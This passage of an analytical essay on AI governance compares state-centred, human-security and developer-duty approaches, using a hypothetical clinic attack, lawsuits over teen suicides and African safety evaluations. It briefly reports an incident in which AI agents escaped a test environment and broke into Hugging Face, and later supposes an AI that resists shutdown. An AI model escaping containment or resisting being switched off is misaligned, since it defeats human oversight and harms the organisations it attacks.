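Domino and Weedon give two examples from 2026. In the first, Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended after US officials raised national-security concerns. In the second, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists wrote about a "rogue" agent and AI out of control. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, although they described several human decisions about the set-up that had contributed to the break-in. Domino and Weedon think such accounts encourage people to see risk as something inside the model that only the laboratories and their technical evaluators can manage.

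Two news stories can illustrate this effect but cannot show how common it is. The Hugging Face case also fits poorly with the contrast Domino and Weedon draw between imagined catastrophes and what AI is doing to people now, because the agents actually broke into another organisation. If they had broken into a hospital, the same event would have concerned both people worried about losing control of AI and people worried about patients.

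Other writers share this starting point. Jones (2023), writing for the think tank Chatham House, argues that human rights should be the baseline for AI governance and that governments, especially those of Britain and the United States, have largely overlooked them. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* would widen the idea of AI risk to include environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few corporations.

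Timnit Gebru, the AI researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in a CNN interview that presenting AI primarily as a matter of national security does not help society, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Talk of geopolitical rivalry and future autonomous machines draws attention away from discrimination and the power of a few companies, and it can also take decisions about AI out of public debate. Gebru wants citizens to help decide which technologies companies build and who is accountable for them. Her position is close to the Commission's idea of empowerment, though she bases it on citizens' choice rather than human security.

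National-security officials pay some attention to ordinary people. According to Fakti.bg, US senators warned in November that AI could outpace efforts to protect banks, hospitals and energy systems. Gebru's objection is stronger for harms such as biased hiring, which hurts people even when no foreign rival is involved.

Other work argues from justice or from AI's effects on society. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats preventing harm in practice as the goal and argues that even well-run tests of a model are not enough to achieve it. At the clinic, a test of the model's hacking ability would not reveal that the nurses had no paper copy of anyone's doses.

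*Governing AI Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, calls for "people-centred" policy and draws on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI. It welcomes the declaration that 90 countries endorsed after a February 2026 summit in India, including its goals of widening access to AI and retraining workers, but notes that such agreements mostly rest on voluntary frameworks.

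The closest thing to a test of the premise about officials comes from Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They call their approach society-centred and take it from Amartya Sen's theory of justice, in which *niti* means rules and institutions and *nyaya* means what those institutions actually deliver to people. They ask four questions of any AI rule:

- Who is affected?
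- What harm does somebody track?
- Where can a person complain?
- Who has the authority to correct the harm?

The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, some before and some after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. They also examined 49 governance documents from 19 states. An AI model helped classify the text, and people reviewed the results. North Carolina already had rules in force that let the government know which AI systems it was running. Its agencies had to notify people whom AI might affect, but by its own terms the same framework created no enforceable right. AI-specific procedures for challenging or correcting a decision were only advisory.

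Gaikwad and colleagues found something similar in federal policy. US agencies have had to list their uses of AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements to notify the public and let people opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed both but kept the lists, which give the government information.

These findings fit the idea that a government first builds what it needs to see for itself, but they do not show that concern for state security is the cause. Gaikwad and colleagues partly attribute the gap in North Carolina to divided authority and limited capacity, and the state's roadmap assigns people and dates to the missing protections. A government devoted to its people's welfare could have the same gap if it had too few staff.

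### Is human security too broad to guide anyone?

Roland Paris (2001), a political scientist, made the best-known objection in *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* He called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and said it offered little help to policymakers choosing between competing goals. He proposed keeping it only as a label for a broad area of research within security studies.

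If AI harms such as biased hiring, online hate, autonomous weapons and spoiled vaccines all threaten human security, an official who can fund only one programme still doesn't know which harm to address.

One reply is to narrow the concept, as the *Human Security Report* does by covering only violence, partly because other annual reports already deal with poverty and disease. That scope works for a statistical publication, but applied to AI it would cover autonomous weapons and exclude a family that lost its benefits because of a faulty program. Cases like that family's are the sort that draw people to human security.

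Another reply sets a minimum severity for threats but leaves their type open. Sabina Alkire, an economist who worked for the Commission on Human Security, took this approach in developing the idea of a vital core, which can be protected without protecting everything that makes life go well. Taylor Owen's *Challenges and opportunities for defining and measuring human security* similarly proposes a definition that admits many kinds of threat but sets a threshold of severity. A poor film recommendation would fall below any sensible threshold, while the loss of a family's food money would exceed it. Many cases lie in between, so somebody still has to decide where to set the threshold.

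In *Rethinking Human Security* (2001), King and Murray define a person's human security as the number of future years that person can expect to live outside "generalized poverty". A person is in generalized poverty when they fall below a basic threshold in any key domain of life, such as income, health, education or political freedom. King and Murray calculate the number by estimating, for each future year, the probability that the person will be alive and above every threshold, then adding up the probabilities.

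Suppose a woman can expect 30 more years above every threshold. A welfare agency then introduces a fraud-detection model that gives her a 5% chance of wrongly losing her income and spending three of those years in poverty. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 years, or about 55 days, and her human security falls from 30 years to 29.85. The same arithmetic lets an official compare very different threats, as in these invented cases:

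| Threat to one person | Probability | Years lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud-detection model wrongly stops her income | 5% | 3 | 0.15 years |
| A cyberattack on a hospital leads to her death | 0.1% | 40 | 0.04 years |
| A spy copies a ministry's files, with no effect on anyone's life | 10% | 0 | 0 years |

If 100,000 people face each of the first two threats, the expected losses are 15,000 years from the first and 4,000 from the second. If the official can afford either a review process that halves the risk of wrongly stopped income or hospital defences that remove the risk of death entirely, the review process saves 7,500 years and the defences save 4,000. The official should therefore fund the review process, even though only the other threat kills people. This is the kind of definite priority that Paris said the concept could not supply, though some people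 will find it hard to accept.

The method also has problems. King and Murray chose very low thresholds so that nobody could deny that a person below them was deprived. Their income line was $365 a year at 1985 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. If a biased model rejected a mortgage application from a family in a rich country, the family would still be far above that line. A government could use a national poverty line instead, as the fraud-detection example assumes, but the answer then depends heavily on which line it picks.

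The measure can also leave out harm to the worst-off. If a man is below the income threshold and will remain there, losing his health, his vote or even his life changes nothing in the calculation, because he had no years above the threshold to lose. This is a serious defect for an approach that claims to begin with the people least able to recover. An analyst could fix it by counting how far below the threshold people fall, but would then have to decide how much each kind of deprivation matters.

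Finally, the calculation requires data on the income, health and freedom of the same individuals, as well as the probability of each harm. For new AI systems, these probabilities are mostly guesses. Orencio et al. (2015) reported that researchers still had no universal method for putting human security into practice.

Paris is right that the phrase "human security" sets no priorities by itself. To set priorities with it, somebody must first choose a threshold, and that choice is partly political. State security also requires such judgements, since a defence ministry has no formula for ranking the theft of an AI model against an incident at the border.

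### Does it add anything to human rights?

In 2004 the journal *Security Dialogue* published 21 short commentaries on human security, which Owen (2004) summarised. In one of the most critical, the international relations scholar Barry Buzan argued that a concept of security centred on individuals is hard to distinguish from human rights and adds little to the analysis.

The Commission on Human Security had tried to answer this a year earlier. It said that human security helps identify which rights are at stake in a particular situation, while human rights help settle how to protect people and who has a duty to do it. Gasper distinguishes human-security analysis by its method, which is to study people's exposure to misfortune and their ability to prepare for it, cope with it and recover.

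Patients at the clinic could be in danger even if nobody had violated a right. An ageing server, a missing backup and a long road to the next hospital would be enough. A human-security analyst would look for such weaknesses before an attack and ask which patients would suffer most. A human rights lawyer could fairly reply that due diligence also requires governments to look ahead. The two approaches therefore differ in emphasis, but this can affect whether anyone inspects the clinic in time.

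Rights offer several things that human security lacks. Jones points to tests of necessity and proportionality, which help balance one person's rights against other interests, and to existing ways of obtaining a remedy. If an algorithm stops a woman's income, a right of appeal is more useful to her than an official finding that she is insecure.

Buzan's objection therefore counts somewhat against the term "human security" but very little against the argument. Domino and Weedon do without the term, as do Gaikwad and colleagues, and none of the three premises depends on it. A government that disliked the term could accept the premises and write its policy in the language of human rights.

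### Security in the name of humanity

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a different worry, about what happens when somebody claims security on behalf of everyone. They are responding to Nathan Sears, who proposed "existential security" in 2020 as a framework for the survival of humanity and contrasted it with national and human security. Sears drew on the theory of securitisation, which describes how people present an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

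Hobson and Corry find trouble at each step of this move:

- The claim to speak for "humanity" hides large differences in who causes extreme risks and who is exposed to them. People with power have also often decided who counted as fully human.
- A threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be distant and uncertain. If emergency measures are justified against mere risks, there is no obvious point at which they should stop. Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet.
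- Modern ideas of security grew up around sovereign states. People who apply them to the planet may carry over the habits of national security, including the belief that somebody must have the power to decide on the exception.

They fear that a global security elite will pursue the interests of powerful countries and call them the interests of humanity. With AI, a few governments might claim the right to monitor every large computing centre in the world except their own, in the name of human survival.

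Most of this does not apply to human security. The Commission wanted to protect individuals, partly because larger groups can mistreat their own members, and it wanted those individuals to take part in the decisions. The General Assembly's version rules out force and keeps each government in the lead. An approach based on how a measure affects each person would count the surveillance itself as a possible harm.

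But Hobson and Corry also note that liberal governments have justified wars and interventions in terms of "securing life and the human", and the same charge applies to human security. *Contesting Sovereignty* raises the question in its subtitle of whether human security is a new justification for war. Anyone who says that people's safety matters more than a state's borders gives a powerful government an argument for crossing those borders. The General Assembly's safeguards reduce the danger, but a government that wants to intervene can ignore them because the resolution has no legal force.

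Human security can take account of extinction without treating humanity as a single thing to protect. King and Murray leave future generations out of their measure. By that measure, a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone takes an expected 0.04 years from a person with 40 good years ahead, the same as a 0.1% chance of dying alone. Across billions of people, that is an enormous loss and a strong reason to act. Many people who worry about extinction think it would be far worse than the sum of those deaths, because it would also prevent all future lives. To count those lives, they need a referent object larger than the people now alive, and must then answer Hobson and Corry's question about who speaks for it.

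## The case for placing duties on developers first

People who would place duties on developers first have less need to decide who speaks for humanity. They start with a particular company and a person its product may hurt. They think the company owes that person protection even if no government requires it.

Proponents argue that whoever creates a risk, knows most about it and profits from it should be held responsible for it first. A developer chooses what to train a model on, what the model should refuse and when to release it. Its staff see test results and complaints before anyone else, and can search conversation logs that outsiders will never read. The developer also expects to make money from the model, so it seems unfair to make people who gain nothing from it bear the losses.

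The party that creates a risk may not be the one that knows about it or profits from it. In the hypothetical attack on the rural clinic, the criminals created most of the danger. Profit is an even less reliable basis for assigning duties. Character.ai, whose app lets people chat with simulated characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive wrote that it had struggled with profitability "at all times", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Google had signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company in 2024 and rehired its two founders, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. Knowledge is probably the strongest ground for a duty to prevent harm, because unforeseen harm is hard to prevent.

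### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of companies

The *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, set out the responsibilities of companies alongside the duties of states. Every company, wherever it operates, should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm in which it is involved. This responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and it goes beyond obeying national law. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by pointing out that a country where its system is used has no law on AI.

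The main tool is human rights due diligence, a process inside a company that differs from the state's legal duty of due diligence despite the similar name. Staff assess the harm the company might do, act on what they find, track whether the action worked and tell outsiders about it. They must consider risks to people as well as to the company, so a harm counts even if nobody is likely to sue over it.

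The Principles predate modern chatbots, but it is fairly clear what they would require of a frontier developer:

- Before release, the developer would work out whose rights the model could harm, starting early in development and checking again before launch. It would consult the people at risk, or independent experts if that was impossible. For a chatbot that teenagers use, this could mean talking to parents and crisis counsellors, and testing conversations that last for months. Somebody would need the authority and budget to act on the findings. If the company couldn't fix everything at once, it would begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible.
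- After release, it would repeat the assessment as people found new uses for the model, and publish enough for outsiders to judge its response. It would also run a complaints channel that was open to people who had never been its customers, such as the clinic's nurses. Using the channel must not cost anyone the right to go to court.
- After harm, its obligations would depend on how it was involved.

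| The company's involvement | Possible AI example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It caused the harm | It trains a model on patients' private records without permission | Stop, and provide or cooperate in a remedy |
| It contributed to the harm | It releases a model that its own tests showed would write ransomware, and a gang uses it | Stop contributing, use its influence over others to reduce the remaining harm, and provide or cooperate in a remedy |
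| Its product is linked to the harm only through a business relationship | A welfare ministry secretly breaks the company's rules and uses the model to cut off benefits | Use its influence over the ministry, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. It need not provide the remedy itself |

If the developer ignored its own test results, it contributed to the harm suffered by the clinic's patients. But if it took sensible precautions and the gang defeated them, its lawyers could argue that the product was only linked to the attack, and the patients could then expect no remedy from the company under the Principles.

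### What a claimant must prove

A company can ignore all of this without necessarily breaking the law, because the Guiding Principles leave legal liability to each country. Liability lets a harmed person sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act. In product liability, the area of law covering injuries from products, a claim can usually be based on negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, or on strict liability, which does not.

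| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What she need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused her injury | That the chatbot is legally a product |
| Strict product liability | The chatbot is a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused her injury | That the company was careless |
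| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting | The activity belongs in this class and caused her injury | Carelessness or a defect |

Some lawyers have proposed extending the rule about blasting to the most dangerous AI models. The suits over chatbots mostly rely on the other two kinds of claim.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence: a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm the precaution would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an alert for parents would cost a developer $2 million a year and remove a 50% yearly chance of a death for which a court would award $10 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million a year, so leaving out the alert is negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures. Here, the best evidence about the probability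 would be in the company's logs, which the family could demand only in a lawsuit.

If only one family in ten would sue and win, the company can expect to pay $500,000 a year, so it saves money by omitting the alert. Liability therefore protects people less well when victims are poor, live abroad or don't know that a model was involved.

California's rules on design defects help claimants somewhat. A court can find a design defective because the product is less safe than ordinary users would expect, or because the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company, which has the relevant information, must prove that the benefits were greater.

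Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. The claimant has to show that the product made a real difference and that the injury was not too remote from what the company did. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier conduct, though there are exceptions.

American companies also have defences based on free speech and on Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Claimants try to avoid both defences by challenging the product's design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes courts accepting this approach in some social media cases. It also describes a New York gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which the judge dismissed addiction claims because product liability there required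 physical injury. Under that rule, someone who was refused a mortgage because of a biased model would need a different law, such as one against discrimination.

### The suits over young people's deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.ai, its founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026), Garcia alleged that Character.ai lacked proper safeguards against an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot that led her son to withdraw from his family. She also alleged that the platform responded inadequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that Google had previously denied any role in designing or managing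 Character.ai's model.

In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's claims about defective design and missing warnings go ahead. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling established that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq says the ruling left that open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the judge found that it was. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas its characters expressed. She was deciding only whether the suit could continue.

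In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit before trial, along with four others, on undisclosed terms. A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial would. But no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused Setzer's death, so the next family to sue has to argue both points from the beginning.

Families who sue Character.ai now may find little left to collect. The company was losing $8–9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, which it blamed partly on its potential legal liabilities. On 2 December 2026 it announced that it would sell its app and business to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, for $24.7 million in cash, and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The two sales would cover about five months of losses. They still needed a judge's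 approval, and the next day state attorneys general who opposed them asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

Much of the company's value had already left with its employees. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney hired 66 of the 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years. The judge did not approve the liability releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, but left them for possible later review. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that buys another can inherit its human rights risks, but bankruptcy law often allows a buyer to take the assets free of old claims.

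The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and the suit is still open. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also say that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is right, it is good evidence that a safer design was practical, though OpenAI could reply that abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager is also dangerous.

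OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and blames his "misuse" of it, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company says that he told the chatbot he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. That history bears on what would have happened without ChatGPT, and a jury would have to take it seriously. OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. This argument seems weaker, because a company that forbids such questions has evidently foreseen them and can hardly call the use "unforeseeable", as OpenAI's filing does.

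In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in one court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the families' motion, which described eight of the suits, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the latest reported step, the court approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs on 4 August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Almost a year after the Raines sued, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused their son's death.

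A newer suit comes from Lebanon, which has no frontier developer. The parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15 in April 2026, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities. They want damages, and restrictions on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. The family could sue without the Lebanese government bringing the claim for them, but they needed American lawyers willing to take it.

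People who never used the model face further obstacles. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports a ruling in the case of a man who killed his mother and then himself. The federal judge observed that proving ChatGPT caused the suicide would not necessarily prove it caused the mother's death. The clinic's patients would face the same obstacles, because any harm from the model reached them through a criminal's actions.

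### Owing a duty and enforcing it

Critics reply that putting developers first is an indirect way of putting states first, because states make and enforce the liability rules on which developers' duties depend. The Guiding Principles themselves call states "the primary duty-bearers under international human rights law".

But, as in car safety law, the party that enforces a duty need not be the party that owes it. A landlord owes a tenant a working boiler, and a court can order the repair. A landlord who leaves the boiler broken wrongs the tenant even if she never sues, while the court wrongs her only if it refuses her a fair hearing. Similarly, if a developer ignores a dangerous test result in a country whose courts barely function, the developer fails in its own duty, and the government fails in a separate duty to provide a remedy.

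The Guiding Principles say that companies should remedy harm they helped to cause, and that states should make sure victims can obtain a remedy. Describing states as the primary duty-bearers reflects a body of law that mainly binds states, and doesn't settle who should act first when a chatbot endangers a child. Still, the Principles establish only that a company's responsibility is independent of the state's. The case for putting the company's responsibility first therefore depends on the company's knowledge and control.

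The distinction holds up in theory, but an unenforced duty may protect nobody. The Principles list barriers that cause valid claims to fail, including legal costs, the exclusion of migrants from equal protection, and the closure of home-state courts to victims who cannot get justice where they live. The refugee at the clinic could face all of them. Governments have also been slow to involve the people who would enforce these duties. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Governing AI* reports that judges and other justice officials were mostly absent from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

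### Who decides what counts as harm

Another objection is that a company that bears the first duty will also define it. Its staff will write the list of harms, choose the tests and grade the results. Domino and Weedon have the same worry about the lists of risks that AI companies publish.

Supporters answer that the law should set the duties and that companies should owe them to the people affected, who could then sue. Claimants describe the harm in their own words. Garcia, for example, complained of a child's attachment to a simulated character, which a test of single answers would probably miss. Such complaints seem to have had some effect. Character.ai stopped under-18s from holding back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, and OpenAI added parental controls. Journalists and legislators were also pressing both companies, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits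 alone.

Legal duties reduce, but do not eliminate, companies' power to define harm. Companies lobby over the wording of laws, although under the Guiding Principles their lobbying should be consistent with human rights. Courts also recognise some harms more readily than others, especially a serious injury to one identifiable person. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to a million people, perhaps none of them could prove a loss worth suing over.

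Liability is weakest for catastrophes because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $1 billion would pay no more for causing $100 billion of damage than for causing $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit somewhat. For harm that no company could repay, duties have to take effect before release, and someone other than a future claimant has to check that the developer has met them.

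### Common ground with the other positions

People who would place duties on developers first agree with supporters of the state-centred approach that protection has to come through law. Both want working courts and legislatures that can bind companies, and both could support the same statute on safety testing. They disagree about who should answer first when something goes wrong. Supporters of the developer-first approach would begin by asking why the company chose to release the system, rather than why the government allowed it.

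Those who would place duties on developers first agree with advocates of human security that governance should protect individual people, since the developer owes its duty to them. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also pay special attention to groups at greater risk of marginalisation, which is close to starting with the people least able to recover. But a lawsuit needs a defendant whose conduct caused the injury, and AI companies did not cause some of the clinic's weaknesses, such as its missing backup.

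## Where people are vulnerable to AI harm

The clinic's missing backup matters to all three positions because the damage an AI model contributes to depends partly on what the model can do and partly on the condition of the people and systems it reaches. The model's developer and the developer's home government can prevent more harm than anyone else if the model's capabilities matter most, but more of the work falls to hospitals, local governments and their funders if local conditions do.

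### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers often treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied this to existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A major earthquake is dangerous only if buildings or institutions stand in the earthquake zone and can fail. If the hazard, exposure or vulnerability is zero, so is the risk. An earthquake under an empty desert, for example, kills nobody because nobody is exposed to it.

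Liu and colleagues thought that research on existential risk had focused too much on hazards, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and superintelligent AI. They argued that civilisation might also collapse when a minor shock spreads through a fragile system. Their examples of fragility were the world's dependence on a few staple crops and on the same industrial control systems. Removing one dramatic hazard could make policymakers feel safe while these weaknesses remained.

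They also sorted vulnerabilities by origin, using categories close to those that lawyers use to assign blame. The clinic can illustrate them:

- Omission: nobody put a defence in place. The clinic has no offline copy of its records.
- Negligence: people built something badly or failed to repair it. Every clinic in the region runs the same flawed software, so one attack works on all of them.
- Intention: somebody keeps the weakness on purpose. An intelligence service knows about the flaw and stays silent, so that it can use the flaw against a rival.

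A fourth category covers weaknesses that come with being alive, such as needing food and water, which law can do little about. The intelligence service is the hardest case for a government that claims to protect its people by protecting the state, because the service leaves the country's hospitals open to attack for the sake of national security.

This scheme sorts risks but does not measure them. The formula also works less well for crime than for earthquakes, because criminals choose their targets. A gang may pick hospitals with poor defences, or rich ones that can pay a ransom, so the condition of the target can change the chance of an attack.

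### Halving the hazard or closing the gap

Suppose that in each of two countries 10 million people depend on hospitals that an AI-assisted attack could shut down. The chance of an attack is 1% a year in both. In the better-prepared country an attack would seriously harm 2% of these people, and in the other it would harm 20%. The expected harm each year is:

- Better-prepared country: 0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 people
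- Worse-prepared country: 0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.20 = 20,000 people

These are averages. In most years nothing happens, but an attack on the worse-prepared country would harm 2 million people at once.

| Measure | Expected harm, better-prepared country | Expected harm, worse-prepared country | People spared each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| A safeguard in the model halves the chance of attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
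| The worse-prepared country catches up | 2,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Halving the hazard spares 1,000 people in the better-prepared country and 10,000 in its worse-prepared neighbour. Raising the worse-prepared country to the other's standard instead spares 18,000.

Vulnerability and the hazard are multiplied together, so cutting either by the same proportion has the same effect, and neither is more important in general. Halving either one in the worse-prepared country would spare 10,000 people there. Catching up spares more than that in this example because it removes 90% of the vulnerability. A safeguard that prevented 90% of attacks would spare still more, 19,800 people across the two countries. The comparison depends on how large the gap in vulnerability is, what it would cost to close, and how long that would take.

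The result can reverse depending on how soon each measure takes effect and how long it lasts. Suppose the safeguard works from the first day, while the hospitals improve steadily and need ten years to catch up. With no action, the worse-prepared country would expect 200,000 people to suffer serious harm over the decade. The safeguard would spare 100,000 of them and the hospital programme about 90,000. But if another developer released an equally capable model without the safeguard after two years, the safeguard would have spared only 20,000 people, and the hospital programme would have been the better choice.

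### Hazards that overwhelm everyone

Local preparation does little against a hazard that overwhelms every defence. For example, two countries of 10 million people might each face a 1% annual chance of an outbreak of an engineered disease. If the disease would kill 90% of people in the better-prepared country and 95% in the other, the expected deaths are 90,000 and 95,000 a year. Raising the worse-prepared country to its neighbour's standard would save an expected 5,000 lives a year. Halving the chance of an outbreak in both countries would save 92,500, so control at the source matters far more.

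Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure matter little or not at all for a small set of enormous hazards. Their clearest examples come from speculative physics, such as a particle experiment that makes Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. An AI system that outmatched every government and resisted being switched off would probably belong in the same group, since protections such as a hospital's offline records would not help much. Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection can save many people from a moderately severe disease, but perhaps few from the worst one that somebody could design.

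Some of the dispute over whether to govern models or protect people is therefore about which hazards are likely. Somebody who mainly expects ransomware and faulty software has good reason to spend money on clinics, while somebody who expects AI to escape human control within a few years will think clinics are irrelevant. Both could accept the formula and think that only people matter.

### Severe risks in African countries

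AI developers and testing bodies design most safety evaluations for conditions in rich countries. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that these tests can miss ways a model might cause a disaster in an African country.

They draw a lesson from the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where public health systems were too weak to treat existing cases and many affected areas had hardly any health infrastructure. Regions facing the same hazard differed in their vulnerability and exposure to it.

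In sub-Saharan Africa, only 40% of health facilities have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, while the WHO considers 4.45 necessary for universal care. Exposure to AI is rising. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The tools are meant to relieve the staff shortage, but that shortage also leaves fewer people to notice when a tool is wrong.

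Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people over several months or hundreds within weeks, or if it could cost a country 5% of its annual GDP. They set the threshold for human harm by looking at recent disasters, including Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis of 2010, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months.

The economic threshold departs further from what companies do. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both refer to damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual output and more than 150% of Kenya's. A threshold that scales with the economy gives very different figures:

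| Country | Approximate GDP | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million |

The British figure is close to the companies' own threshold, but Kenya could lose half a year's output and still be far below it. This is a strong criticism of the company frameworks, and the companies could answer it by changing a line of text. It applies less to American state laws. California and New York both use a threshold of $1 billion, which would cover a severe loss in Kenya, though São Tomé and Príncipe could lose its whole economy and the loss would still be below the threshold.

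The taxonomy also requires amplification, meaning that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI, and suddenness, so a thousand deaths spread over a decade would not qualify. These conditions keep the category small enough to test for, but they exclude many of the harms that worry advocates of human security, such as a diagnostic tool that makes care slightly worse for years.

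The amplification test also fits poorly with an analysis that multiplies three factors together. If the gang could not have attacked the clinic without the model, the model passes the test. But the patients might also have escaped harm if the clinic had kept an offline copy, so the test cannot show that the model is the best place to intervene.

Ireri and colleagues want evaluators to test models under conditions that a typical laboratory test leaves out:

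- Language: whether safeguards hold in languages with little training data, and when people switch between languages in mid-conversation.
- Oversight: whether a system stays safe when the power or the internet fails and its human supervisor cannot step in.
- Scarcity: how an AI agent plans when staff, supplies or data run short.
- Conflict: whether a model will write incitement that exploits local ethnic or political divisions, provide information for choosing targets, or help somebody obtain biological or chemical materials.

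They suggest that AI specialists estimate what a model can do, while local health officials and conflict analysts judge what would follow. Even second-hand, hardware that can run the largest openly available models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, so they ask developers to offer African researchers computing grants and access to models.

The paper makes a good case that existing tests have a gap, but it reports no tests of its own, so it doesn't show that models do more damage in African countries. Ireri and colleagues looked for Africa-specific forms of misalignment, in which a model fails to follow human intentions, and found none. They concluded that African conditions are more likely to reveal flaws that exist everywhere. That conclusion supports fixing the model, because repairing a flaw exposed by a test in Lagos also protects people in London.

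### What governments have put in place

Governments can reduce their people's vulnerability through laws and institutions. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed how far 135 countries and jurisdictions had done so. Researchers in each country answered a survey of up to 382 questions covering November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team checked the answers.

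The index scores each country from 0 to 100 on five equally weighted subjects: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Within each subject, government policy counts for 60% of the score, wider conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity for 30%, and the work of civil society for 10%. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy.

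The average score was about 35. Developed economies averaged 55 and developing economies 27.

Since the first edition in 2024, about 30 more countries had adopted a framework (a law, policy or strategy) covering the safety and security of AI systems. Much of this concerned technical matters such as reliability and protection against attack. Frameworks aimed at particular harms to people were less common, and many existed only on paper:

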